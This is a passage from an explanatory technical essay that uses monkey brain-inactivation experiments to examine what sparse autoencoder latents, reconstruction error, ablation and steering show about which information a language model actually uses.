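The classic test of this kind concerns MT, the macaque counterpart of V5/MT+. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990), monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while a weak electric current stimulated neurons in MT. During stimulation, the monkeys more often chose the direction that neurons near the electrode prefer. A general disturbance could make the monkeys less accurate, but it wouldn't bias their answers towards that direction.

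Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report two other findings. Chemical damage to MT impairs monkeys' judgements of motion, and single neurons there are sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance. Together, these results make a strong case that monkeys use MT's information about motion.

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) has been harder to interpret. As a monkey watches the dots, activity in LIP gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is clearer, as if the area were adding up the evidence for one answer. Katz, Yates and colleagues (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016) measured how well a neuron's activity in LIP or MT predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction, the average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

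The researchers then silenced each area in turn with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the dots were moved to a part of the view that the silenced neurons don't cover. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and did not measurably bias the monkeys' choices. Losing LIP therefore seemed not to affect the decisions, even though its activity tracked them more closely than MT's did.

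The drug did work in LIP. Electrodes confirmed that neurons there had stopped firing, and monkeys free to look at either of two targets chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from other areas or a product of long training. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares such signals in MT and V4, another visual area, before and after inactivation to separate their causal and non-causal components.

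Other evidence suggests that LIP does contribute to decisions. Hanks and colleagues (2006) found that stimulating it influenced what the monkeys decided and how long they took. Katz and colleagues object that an electric current can also activate connected areas. But silencing can mislead too, because other neurons may compensate.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found signs of this in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced tissue on one side of the brain in four monkeys, about 1.5 times as much as Katz and colleagues had. In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue less often than before. In most sessions this bias had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened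 from session to session.

Averaging over a long session or many sessions could easily hide such an effect. Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and between sessions and found none, but they may have silenced too few of the relevant neurons to cause a clear deficit. The two experiments also used different motion displays, and judging a display that doesn't require the animal to add up evidence over time may not depend on LIP.

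The newer result makes it likely that LIP normally influences these choices, but it doesn't confirm that LIP adds up the evidence. The effect on sensitivity varied between monkeys, and a bias against one side could come from partial neglect of that side. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that a bias should be expected, because LIP on the other side of the brain still represents the evidence for both answers. Their experiment still shows that an area can have a causal role in a task without being necessary for it, so a lack of effect after silencing is weak evidence that the brain doesn't use the information there.

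### From decoding to reconstruction

Like a decoder's accuracy, an SAE's reconstruction accuracy doesn't show which information later layers use, even though the SAE isn't trained to detect any particular property. If the reconstruction x̂ were identical to the activation x, anything decodable from x would also be decodable from x̂, whether or not later layers used it. A near-complete reconstruction generally retains most of the information they use, along with much that they don't.

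If an SAE trained on the recordings from mouse V1 reconstructed them almost perfectly, a decoder could still read angles from the reconstruction to within a fraction of a degree, and some latents might respond only to a narrow range of angles. This would not show that a mouse could tell those angles apart. An SAE trained on LIP would probably have latents that tracked the monkey's decision. The SAE would look the same whether LIP helped to make the decision or only received the result from elsewhere.

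For de-Wit and colleagues, the important question is what information the rest of the brain can receive from a brain signal, but much of neuroimaging studies what an experimenter can extract from it. In an SAE, the receiver of the latents is the SAE's own decoder, which uses them to reconstruct the activation. Training makes the latents informative for that decoder, which isn't part of the language model.

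The design of most language models also gives a reason to expect unused information in them. Each layer adds its output to the activation it received and passes on the sum. Information that an early layer used therefore stays in the activation unless a later layer cancels it out, even if nothing uses it again.

Models differ from brains in several ways that favour SAEs. Researchers can record every number in a model's activation exactly, so they needn't worry that a result comes from the way cells are arranged within voxels. The fourth premise of the dictum is also more plausible for a language model. A cell in V2 receives input from a small part of V1, but the next layer of a language model receives the whole activation and starts by taking weighted sums of it, usually after rescaling. The layer could therefore read any property that a linear decoder can, but whether it does depends on its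 weights.

SAEs also avoid one source of greed, because no experimenter chooses the labels. Someone who trains a classifier to separate ripe from unripe apples will find any difference between the two sets of recordings, however incidental. An SAE is trained without labels, so if a latent for ripeness appears, it isn't because someone looked for one. The appearance of a recognizable concept is therefore more informative. But SAEs are greedy in another way, since their training favours any pattern that helps to rebuild activations with few latents, whether or not the model uses that pattern. People or other models also introduce labels when they describe what a latent responds to. They base these descriptions on the inputs that activate the latent, so the descriptions cover its sensitivity and perhaps its specificity, but not its functionality.

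As in the comparison with the fruit fly, the greatest advantage of a language model is that it is much easier to intervene on. Salzman and colleagues could stimulate only a cluster of neurons around an electrode, and a drug silences every cell it reaches. In a language model, researchers can change a single direction by a chosen amount, keep the input the same, and measure the effect on each later layer and on the output. The weights also stay fixed between runs, so the model can't gradually learn to do without the missing information, as the monkeys apparently did. Later layers may still compensate within a single run, however (see *What ablating or steering a single latent shows*). As with the mice, a lack of effect applies only to the tasks tested, so a latent that makes no difference on one set of prompts may matter on another.

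## Reconstruction error and what later layers read

An SAE trained to minimize squared error puts its few active latents where activations vary most. Later layers may depend on other directions entirely.

### Variance and effect

Suppose an activation has two entries, x = (10a, b), where a and b are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Suppose later layers read only b. An SAE that returns (10a, 0) has an explained variance of 100/101, or about 0.99, but loses everything the later layers use. An SAE that returns (0, b) has an explained variance of only about 0.01 but leaves the model's output unchanged.

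An SAE that keeps both entries reconstructs the activation exactly, so the model's output doesn't change. But some of the SAE's latents represent a, which no later layer reads.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a real case much like this one before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Activations there vary most in nearly the same direction as the unusually large activations at the first token of each text. At all later tokens, they replaced the component in this direction with the component from a different text. The KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical, was only 0.01, the lowest of the 30 directions with the most variance.

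A standard SAE nevertheless copied this component faithfully. It had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction, while an SAE trained to preserve GPT-2's output had only two latents in that region. The direction may still matter at the first token, where the second SAE also copied it almost perfectly, but its exact value makes very little difference at later tokens.

### Weighing an error by its effect

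Let δ = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error. If δ is small, it changes the output by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation. The squared change is then

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

The squared reconstruction error, δᵀδ, is the same formula with equal weight on every direction. In the example, the output is b, so J = (0, 1). Leaving out 10a gives a squared error of 100 and an effect of 0, while leaving out b gives 1 for both. The network that computes |x| by adding two neurons has J = (1, 1). Changing its activation from (3, 0) to (0, 3) is an error of (−3, 3), which gives a squared error of 18 and an effect of 0.

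For a language model, the output of interest is a set of probabilities. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove that for small errors

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀHJδ

In this version, J describes the effect on the final layer's activation, and the matrix H weights changes to that activation by how much they alter the probabilities. For example, adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) treats the version without H as a simpler special case.

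Wang and colleagues also measured how unequally the directions influence predictions. In GPT-2 small, the effective number of influential directions was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than about eight directions, although the approximation used could find at most 50. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that, at almost every layer, changes in sensitive directions altered predictions by orders of magnitude more than changes of equal size in insensitive ones.

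A model may still need the other directions. J depends on the activation, so each measurement applies to one prediction, and a direction that is irrelevant after one word may be crucial after another. But on any given token, two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect the prediction by very different amounts.

### The loss check

These formulas hold only for small errors, and SAEs often leave a substantial share of the variance unexplained. Researchers therefore usually measure the effect directly, by inserting the SAE's reconstructions into the model and comparing its next-token loss with that of the intact model. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on one token, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

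The loss ignores how the model divides probability among the wrong tokens. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) points out that a reconstruction can therefore look perfect when it is quite bad. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is correct. If the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

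A reconstruction error can lower the loss. Mudarisov and colleagues found that small changes to an activation affect the loss mainly through a first-order term, which can have either sign, so gains on some tokens can offset damage on others. The KL divergence can't be negative, so damage adds up across tokens instead of cancelling.

With either measure, the check tests the reconstruction as a whole, so it doesn't show whether later layers use each latent. In the example, a reconstruction that keeps both entries passes perfectly even though no later layer reads a. If J is the Jacobian, removing a latent with value z and direction d changes the output by about −zJd. The squared size of this change is z²‖Jd‖², which is 0 for a latent with value 10 and direction (1, 0), even though that latent accounts for nearly all of the activation's variance.

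A clear failure is more informative because it means the reconstruction has lost or distorted something the later layers use, though it doesn't show what.

Limiting an SAE to a few latents at a time does not ensure that those latents represent properties the model uses. Under squared error, representing a removes 100 units of error and representing b removes 1, so an SAE with a tight limit drops b first, even if the model uses b and ignores a.

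### What the errors contain

In March 2024, Gurnee tested whether the damage seen in the loss check is more than one would expect from an error of that size. He used SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text, and compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, as measured by KL divergence.

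The gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation at just one token, so it didn't come from errors accumulating over a text. It also didn't come from SAEs' tendency to make activations too short. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, where the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and concluded they were systematic.

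Gurnee's random errors may have been an unfair comparison, as several readers suggested at the time, because they were spread evenly across all directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE's errors probably do too. Suppose that 77 of 768 directions affect a prediction, all equally. A random error has about 10% of its squared length in those directions, and an error of the same size with 30% there does three times the damage.

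Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic random errors. Each error was the difference between two random vectors whose variances and correlations matched those of real activations, or between two real activations from other texts. They found the same gap as Gurnee when they compared the SAE's errors with evenly spread ones, but it largely disappeared with the realistic ones, although the result varied between layers. The SAE's errors are therefore probably about as harmful as realistic random errors. They would be less harmful if training had protected the directions that matter most to the model.

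The same correction affects an argument in favour of SAEs. Pushing an activation along a latent's direction changes the output more than pushing it in an evenly random direction, which seems to show that the model responds to latents. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the larger effect, but when they used the realistic comparison, whether latents had a larger or smaller effect depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

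*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found another difference between activations and sums of latents. A real activation usually sits on a plateau, where small changes hardly affect the output. Artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when they imitated statistical and geometric properties of real latents. GPT-2's output seems to depend on some property of how latents combine, as well as on which ones are present.

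In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) asked what the reconstruction error consists of. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They called the remainder nonlinear error.

The linear part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same at a fixed L0. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, the nonlinear part was about 12% of the activations' variance, whether the SAE had 16,000 latents or a million. Extrapolating the trend suggests that even an unlimited number of latents would leave about 19% of the variance unexplained at that L0. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error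 slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction before inserting it into the model. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Later layers therefore use the nonlinear error, and an explanation based on latents alone leaves it out. Allowing more active latents reduces the nonlinear error, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that allowing too many can also make latents mix features.

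### Training an SAE on the model's output

If squared error rewards the wrong things, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the output instead. Braun and colleagues did this with what they call end-to-end SAEs. In each training step, they insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and adjust the SAE to reduce

KL divergence of the output + L1 penalty

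In the two-entry example, removing the latents for *a* now lowers the penalty without raising the rest of the loss. This training fixes the problem in the example because reconstructing what the model doesn't use no longer reduces the SAE's loss.

The table compares three SAEs trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the loss by similar amounts. GPT-2's own loss was 3.139.

| What the SAE learns to preserve | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
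|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs capture patterns in the data that are not very useful for explaining what the network does. One cluster of latents suggests what these patterns might be. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "step-by-step", while the latents of the SAE in the table's last row responded to "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. The finer distinctions may help to rebuild activations without much improving next-token prediction, although this is only one cluster.

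An SAE trained to preserve the model's output may do so by a route the model doesn't take. Suppose a model adds two neurons to get its output, and on real text the first always carries b while the second is always 0. An SAE that returns (0, b) instead of (b, 0) preserves the output exactly, but it sends the information through a neuron the model never uses for this purpose. The error is (−b, b), which the Jacobian (1, 1) maps to 0, so training on the output can't correct it.

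Braun and colleagues found signs of this in SAEs trained on the output alone. The activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE, although the final probabilities were similar. Two training runs with different seeds also learned quite different latents, so there seem to be many ways to get the same output. At layer 6, the reconstructions had only about 31% of the original length, excluding the first token, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. GPT-2 can largely compensate because its layers rescale the activation before reading it.

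The SAE in the table's last row is trained with an extra loss term, the squared error at all later layers. In the two-neuron example, this term would expose the detour if the next layer passed on the two values separately. In GPT-2, it brought later activations about as close to the originals as the standard SAE did, and runs with different seeds again learned similar latents. But the term also brings back part of the original problem, because copying a lowers the error at later layers even if they only pass a along without using it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

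Lee and Heimersheim later tested whether the latents of end-to-end SAEs influence GPT-2's output more than those of standard SAEs. Contrary to their expectation, pushing activations along end-to-end latents had no more effect, and latents from SAEs trained on the output alone had the least. The test used latents that were inactive on the text in question, so it may not reflect what latents do when active. Still, preserving the output with few latents doesn't guarantee that each one has a strong effect by itself.

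End-to-end training also takes a lot of compute, because every step runs the language model as well as the SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit by using it only at the end of training. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then added a KL divergence term for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in the language model's loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, this method generally matched or beat full end-to-end training, except when only 20 latents could be active.

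Several other small corrections, including a linear adjustment after the SAE, had similar benefits, and combining them added little. Karvonen infers that standard SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. If so, much of the end-to-end advantage may come from adjusting a mostly usable dictionary rather than from finding different features.

An SAE can do considerably better on the loss check without consistently improving what its individual latents represent. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the short final stage made single latents better at detecting known concepts and edits to latents better at changing one fact without affecting others. But it worsened results on a test of whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation.

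### Which readouts survive compression

Another approach is to preserve the information that a linear decoder could read, whether or not the model reads it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* fits two decoders for the same property, one to the original activations and one to the reconstructions, and adds a term to the training loss that grows as their predictions diverge. The paper proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and L0 can each preserve a property that the other distorts, so these two standard metrics don't determine which properties remain readable.

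The paper also works out a simplified case in which the compression can keep only a fixed number of directions. Dropping a direction with variance v costs v under squared error. Under the decoder term, it costs

(v / (v + λ))²

where λ is a penalty that keeps the decoder's weights small. With λ = 0.1, dropping a from the two-entry example costs 0.998 and dropping b costs 0.826. The decoder term thus reduces a 100-fold difference to about 1.2-fold. It still ranks a above b, because the calculation includes nothing about which one the model uses. A researcher who knew that b mattered could reverse the order by giving it about 21% more weight, but that requires knowing in advance what the model reads.

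On one layer of GPT-2 small, the method reduced decoder distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, without increasing squared error. These decoders are refitted to each set of reconstructions, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed. As in the brain experiments, the information a decoder can extract may differ from the information the system uses, so the study also tested the reconstructions inside GPT-2.

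On ordinary text, they changed GPT-2's predictions slightly less than the matching standard SAEs did, with a KL divergence 0.9% to 2.6% lower. On sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 has to continue with "Mary" rather than "John", accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the standard SAEs. These are small effects in one layer of a small model, but they show that average KL divergence on ordinary text can improve while accuracy on a particular task gets worse.

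## What ablating or steering a single latent shows

The loss check tests all of an SAE's latents together. To find out whether later layers use a particular latent, researchers change its contribution to the activation and see what happens to the output. Researchers first used this kind of test before SAEs existed, on properties that a simple classifier could read from a language model.

### Removing a decodable property

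A probe decodes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations, usually with a linear classifier. As with the brain, decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, uses such properties.

The method removes the property from the model's activations. It trains a linear classifier for the property, then subtracts each activation's component along the classifier's weights. For example, a classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. The method repeats this with new classifiers until they do no better than always guessing the most common answer. BERT's last step then predicts words from the remaining activation.

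Deleting directions can harm a model whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly in this test with no directions deleted.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
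| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 94% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions. The starts and ends of phrases are also easy to decode, but removing them did not harm the predictions. Removing grammatical role made the predictions much worse, but this is little evidence that BERT uses it, because deleting 738 random dimensions of the 768 in BERT's activations did nearly as much damage.

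The result for phrases also has limits. In the test above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So the last step does seem to use this information slightly. Layers before the removal may also have used phrase boundaries.

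### Changing one latent

Amnesic probing removes everything that a linear classifier can find out about a property. Ablating a latent removes much less, only the contribution of one direction. If the latent has value z and direction d, the procedure is to run the model up to the SAE's layer, compute z from the activation x, replace x with

x′ = x + (c − z)d

and let the remaining layers run. Setting c to 0 ablates the latent. Some researchers set c to the latent's average value instead, or to its value on another input, which they call patching. Setting c higher than z steers the model towards whatever the latent stands for. If x is (3, 1), d is (0.6, 0.8) and z is 2, ablation gives (1.8, −0.6), and steering to a value of 5 gives (4.8, 3.4).

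This formula leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation. Some experiments instead replace the activation with the altered reconstruction. The fair comparison is then with the unaltered reconstruction, because omitting the error also affects the output.

If ablating a latent changes the output, the output depended on the latent's contribution for those inputs, but the latent's label may still be wrong. In the network that computes |x| from two neurons, the latent labeled "positive" has the direction (1, 0). Ablating it when x is 3 changes the activation from (3, 0) to (0, 0) and the output from 3 to 0. The output changes because ablation removes the size of x along with its sign, and the network uses only the size. To test the label, one has to change the sign alone, as in the earlier example that replaced (3, 0) with (0, 3).

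Steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, which is different from showing that they normally do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output is always x. The second value, h₂, contributes nothing because it is 0 for every input. Someone who set h₂ to 1 would raise the output by 2 and could easily conclude that the network relies on it.

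When ablating a latent has no effect, the first thing to check is whether it was active, because removing a value of 0 changes nothing. If it was active, later layers may not use it, or they may get the same information from other latents. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that the effects of removing components one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

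Later components can also compensate for an ablated latent, which researchers call self-repair. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and others (2023), who found that normally inactive backup components in large language models became active after an ablation. One can measure the repair by ablating twice, first with all later components frozen at their normal values and then with them free to react. Suppose a latent adds u = 1 to the correct word's score, and a backup adds ReLU(0.6 − u), which is normally 0. Ablating the latent lowers the score by 1 if the backup is frozen, but by only 0.4 if it can react, so the backup repairs 60% of the damage. As with the monkeys whose choices recovered while their LIP neurons were still silent, the smaller drop would understate how much the model normally uses the latent.

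### Circuits made of latents

Some of the best evidence that models use SAE latents comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the teacher is" and "the teachers are". For each latent, they estimated its indirect effect, which is how much the output changes when the latent takes its value from the other sentence. They measured the output by

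m = ln P("are") − ln P("is")

For example, suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, so m is −2.08. If setting one latent to the value it has on "The teachers" changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, m rises to −0.69, and the latent's indirect effect is 1.39.

Running the model once per latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effects from gradients, which estimate how the output responds to small changes. They collected the latents with the largest effects into a circuit and tested it with real ablations, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

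They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. Removing a few latents eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, and any self-repair was not enough to restore that ability.

The circuits that are small enough for a person to read are less complete. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues inspected a circuit of 86 nodes. They found some latents that detect the subject's number, some that detect the start of a phrase or clause describing the subject, and some that promote singular or plural verbs. Combining these steps is a sensible way to solve the problem, but the circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Some of the nodes were SAE error terms, which have no known meaning.

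A second experiment tested whether people's labels for latents predict what ablation does. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62%. The researchers inspected the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. After the ablation, the answers matched gender 54% of the time, close to chance, and profession 88%.

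Nobody used the balanced data to choose these latents, so the result confirmed a real prediction based on their labels. Removing 55 neurons worked much less well, with 73% for gender and 76% for profession, even though those neurons were chosen using the balanced data. The main limitation is that the classifier was added to Pythia and trained to pick up any difference between the two groups. The experiment shows that the latents isolate information about gender that a classifier reading the activations can use, but it is weaker evidence about whether Pythia itself uses those latents to predict text.

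*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakens the comparison with neurons. It repeated the verb task on Llama 3.1 8B, using the values of neurons immediately after the non-linear step inside the MLP, the part of a layer that contains them. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which required circuits about a hundred times as large. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, matching the SAE circuits. A small circuit is therefore not special evidence for SAE latents, since the model's own neurons can provide one too.

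In the same study, Arora and colleagues asked Llama fifty questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activity of one neuron by factors between 0 and 2. An automatic description linked the neuron to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. Because the neuron was already active on these questions and its activity was at most doubled, this is better evidence of normal use than pushing an inactive unit to an extreme value. But the result concerns a neuron, which is part of the model in a way that an SAE latent may not be.

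### Latents that track a property without controlling it

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found latents that had clear meanings but no visible effects. They trained two-layer language models on artificial languages they had designed. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, as in "plus 3 5", so a model has to track how many more expressions are needed before it can stop. An SAE on the first layer had a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

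If the model read the count from this latent, forcing the latent to be active should make the model stop after one expression. Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. They set the latent to 0, to its largest value, and to the negative of that value. The model wrote exactly the number of expressions needed every time. In an artificial version of English, a latent that was active only on adjectives also had essentially no effect on the words that followed.

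The model must track the count somehow, because it finishes its expressions correctly. The most likely explanation is that later computation reads the count from other parts of the activation and this latent is only a by-product. The SAEs reconstructed activations well enough that, in the best configuration, models running on the reconstructions still wrote valid expressions more than 99% of the time.

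Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards latents for affecting the output proportionally. When the latents of two tokens are mixed in some proportion, the model's output should be the same mixture of the two original outputs. SAEs trained this way had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the next word as expected. For example, only a noun can directly follow an adjective in this artificial English, and strengthening the adjective latent made nouns more likely. However, strong steering also made the sentences ungrammatical, and the method found no such latents in the languages that require counting. The researchers attribute this second failure to the new term favouring latents with a roughly linear effect on the output, while counting depends on attention, which is highly non-linear.

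A latent can also fail an ablation test because of a fault in the dictionary. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE latent whose direction was most similar to the feature's and ablated it while presenting the feature by itself. Of the 22 latents, 17 were "causally inert" in a deliberately poor SAE, compared with 2 in a good one.

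"Inert" means the latent was never active when its feature was present, so there was nothing to ablate. It doesn't mean the network ignored the feature, because the network's task was to reproduce its input features and it represented these 22 well. Most of the 17 inert latents were poor matches to begin with, which makes that figure less alarming. Bal names only one of them as passing the study's recovery threshold, a similarity of 0.9. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, 3 of the 18 latents that passed the threshold in the poor SAE were inert, and again 2 of 22 in the good one.

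The two inert latents in the good SAE had a similarity above 0.999 to their features. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE learned one latent for each such pair. Bal's measure of similarity ignores the sign, so the latent matched both features almost perfectly, but ReLU let it be active for only one of them. Ablating the two latents had no effect, but pushing the activation backwards along their directions had a very specific one. It raised the other feature's output by 203 and 310 times as much as the average change in the remaining outputs.

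Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using directions estimated from example sentences for 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the 7 latents was never active. These matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Latents, neurons and learned directions

Mueller and colleagues compared SAE latents with other units on a common set of tasks. They started from a hypothesis about a step in the model's computation and tested whether some part of the activation performs that step. For addition, the hypothesis might be that the model carries a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a set of latents represents the carry, replacing their values during the first sum with their values from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

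Their method learns a mask that selects the latents that best produce the predicted changes. It can select neurons in the same way, where "neuron" now means a single entry of the activation. A third method, distributed alignment search, trains new directions to produce the predicted changes instead of choosing from a list. The table shows how often the output changed as predicted in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers.

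| Property | Learned directions | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple questions | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| A city's country | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| A city's language | 62% | 54% | 53% | 45% |
| Carrying the one | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

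Intervening on SAE latents usually worked better than replacing the whole activation, so the latents separate some properties from others. But it worked no better than intervening on neurons, which needs no SAE. No method worked for the carry, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not add by carrying, or may represent the carry non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) gives some indirect support for the second possibility. It reports that methods with non-linear steps brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

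The comparison favors the learned directions over SAE latents, because the researchers chose the properties and trained the directions on the same test used to score them. This explains the gap between learned directions and latents, but not why latents fail to beat neurons, since both used the same kind of mask. SAE latents also have only a weak advantage on similar edits outside this benchmark. On Gemma, directions that had to stay close to their random starting values edited facts about as well as fully trained ones.

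### Does a clear meaning predict a useful effect?

People usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it, but its effect when steered depends on what later layers do with its direction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested how closely the two are related, using 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models.

Each SAE received an interpretability score based on how well a language model could use descriptions of the SAE's latents to predict which texts activate them. For the steering score, another language model rated how well texts written under steering expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score is close to the lowest of these three ratings, so a latent that strongly changes the output but ruins the text scores poorly.

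The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and there was no clear correlation among those with 160 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. These steered 53% better than latents chosen by the best earlier method. When only these latents were used, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Part of this drop may be a statistical effect, because selecting only strong latents leaves less variation in steering to predict. The results are also averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show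 how the two scores relate for individual latents. Still, they give little support to the idea that a latent with a clear meaning must also be useful for steering.

### Interventions that open a dormant pathway

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect through a route that the model never uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with the three-value network described earlier, where the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. They call the h₁ direction disconnected, because h₁ varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the h₂ direction dormant, because changing h₂ would affect the output but h₂ is always 0.

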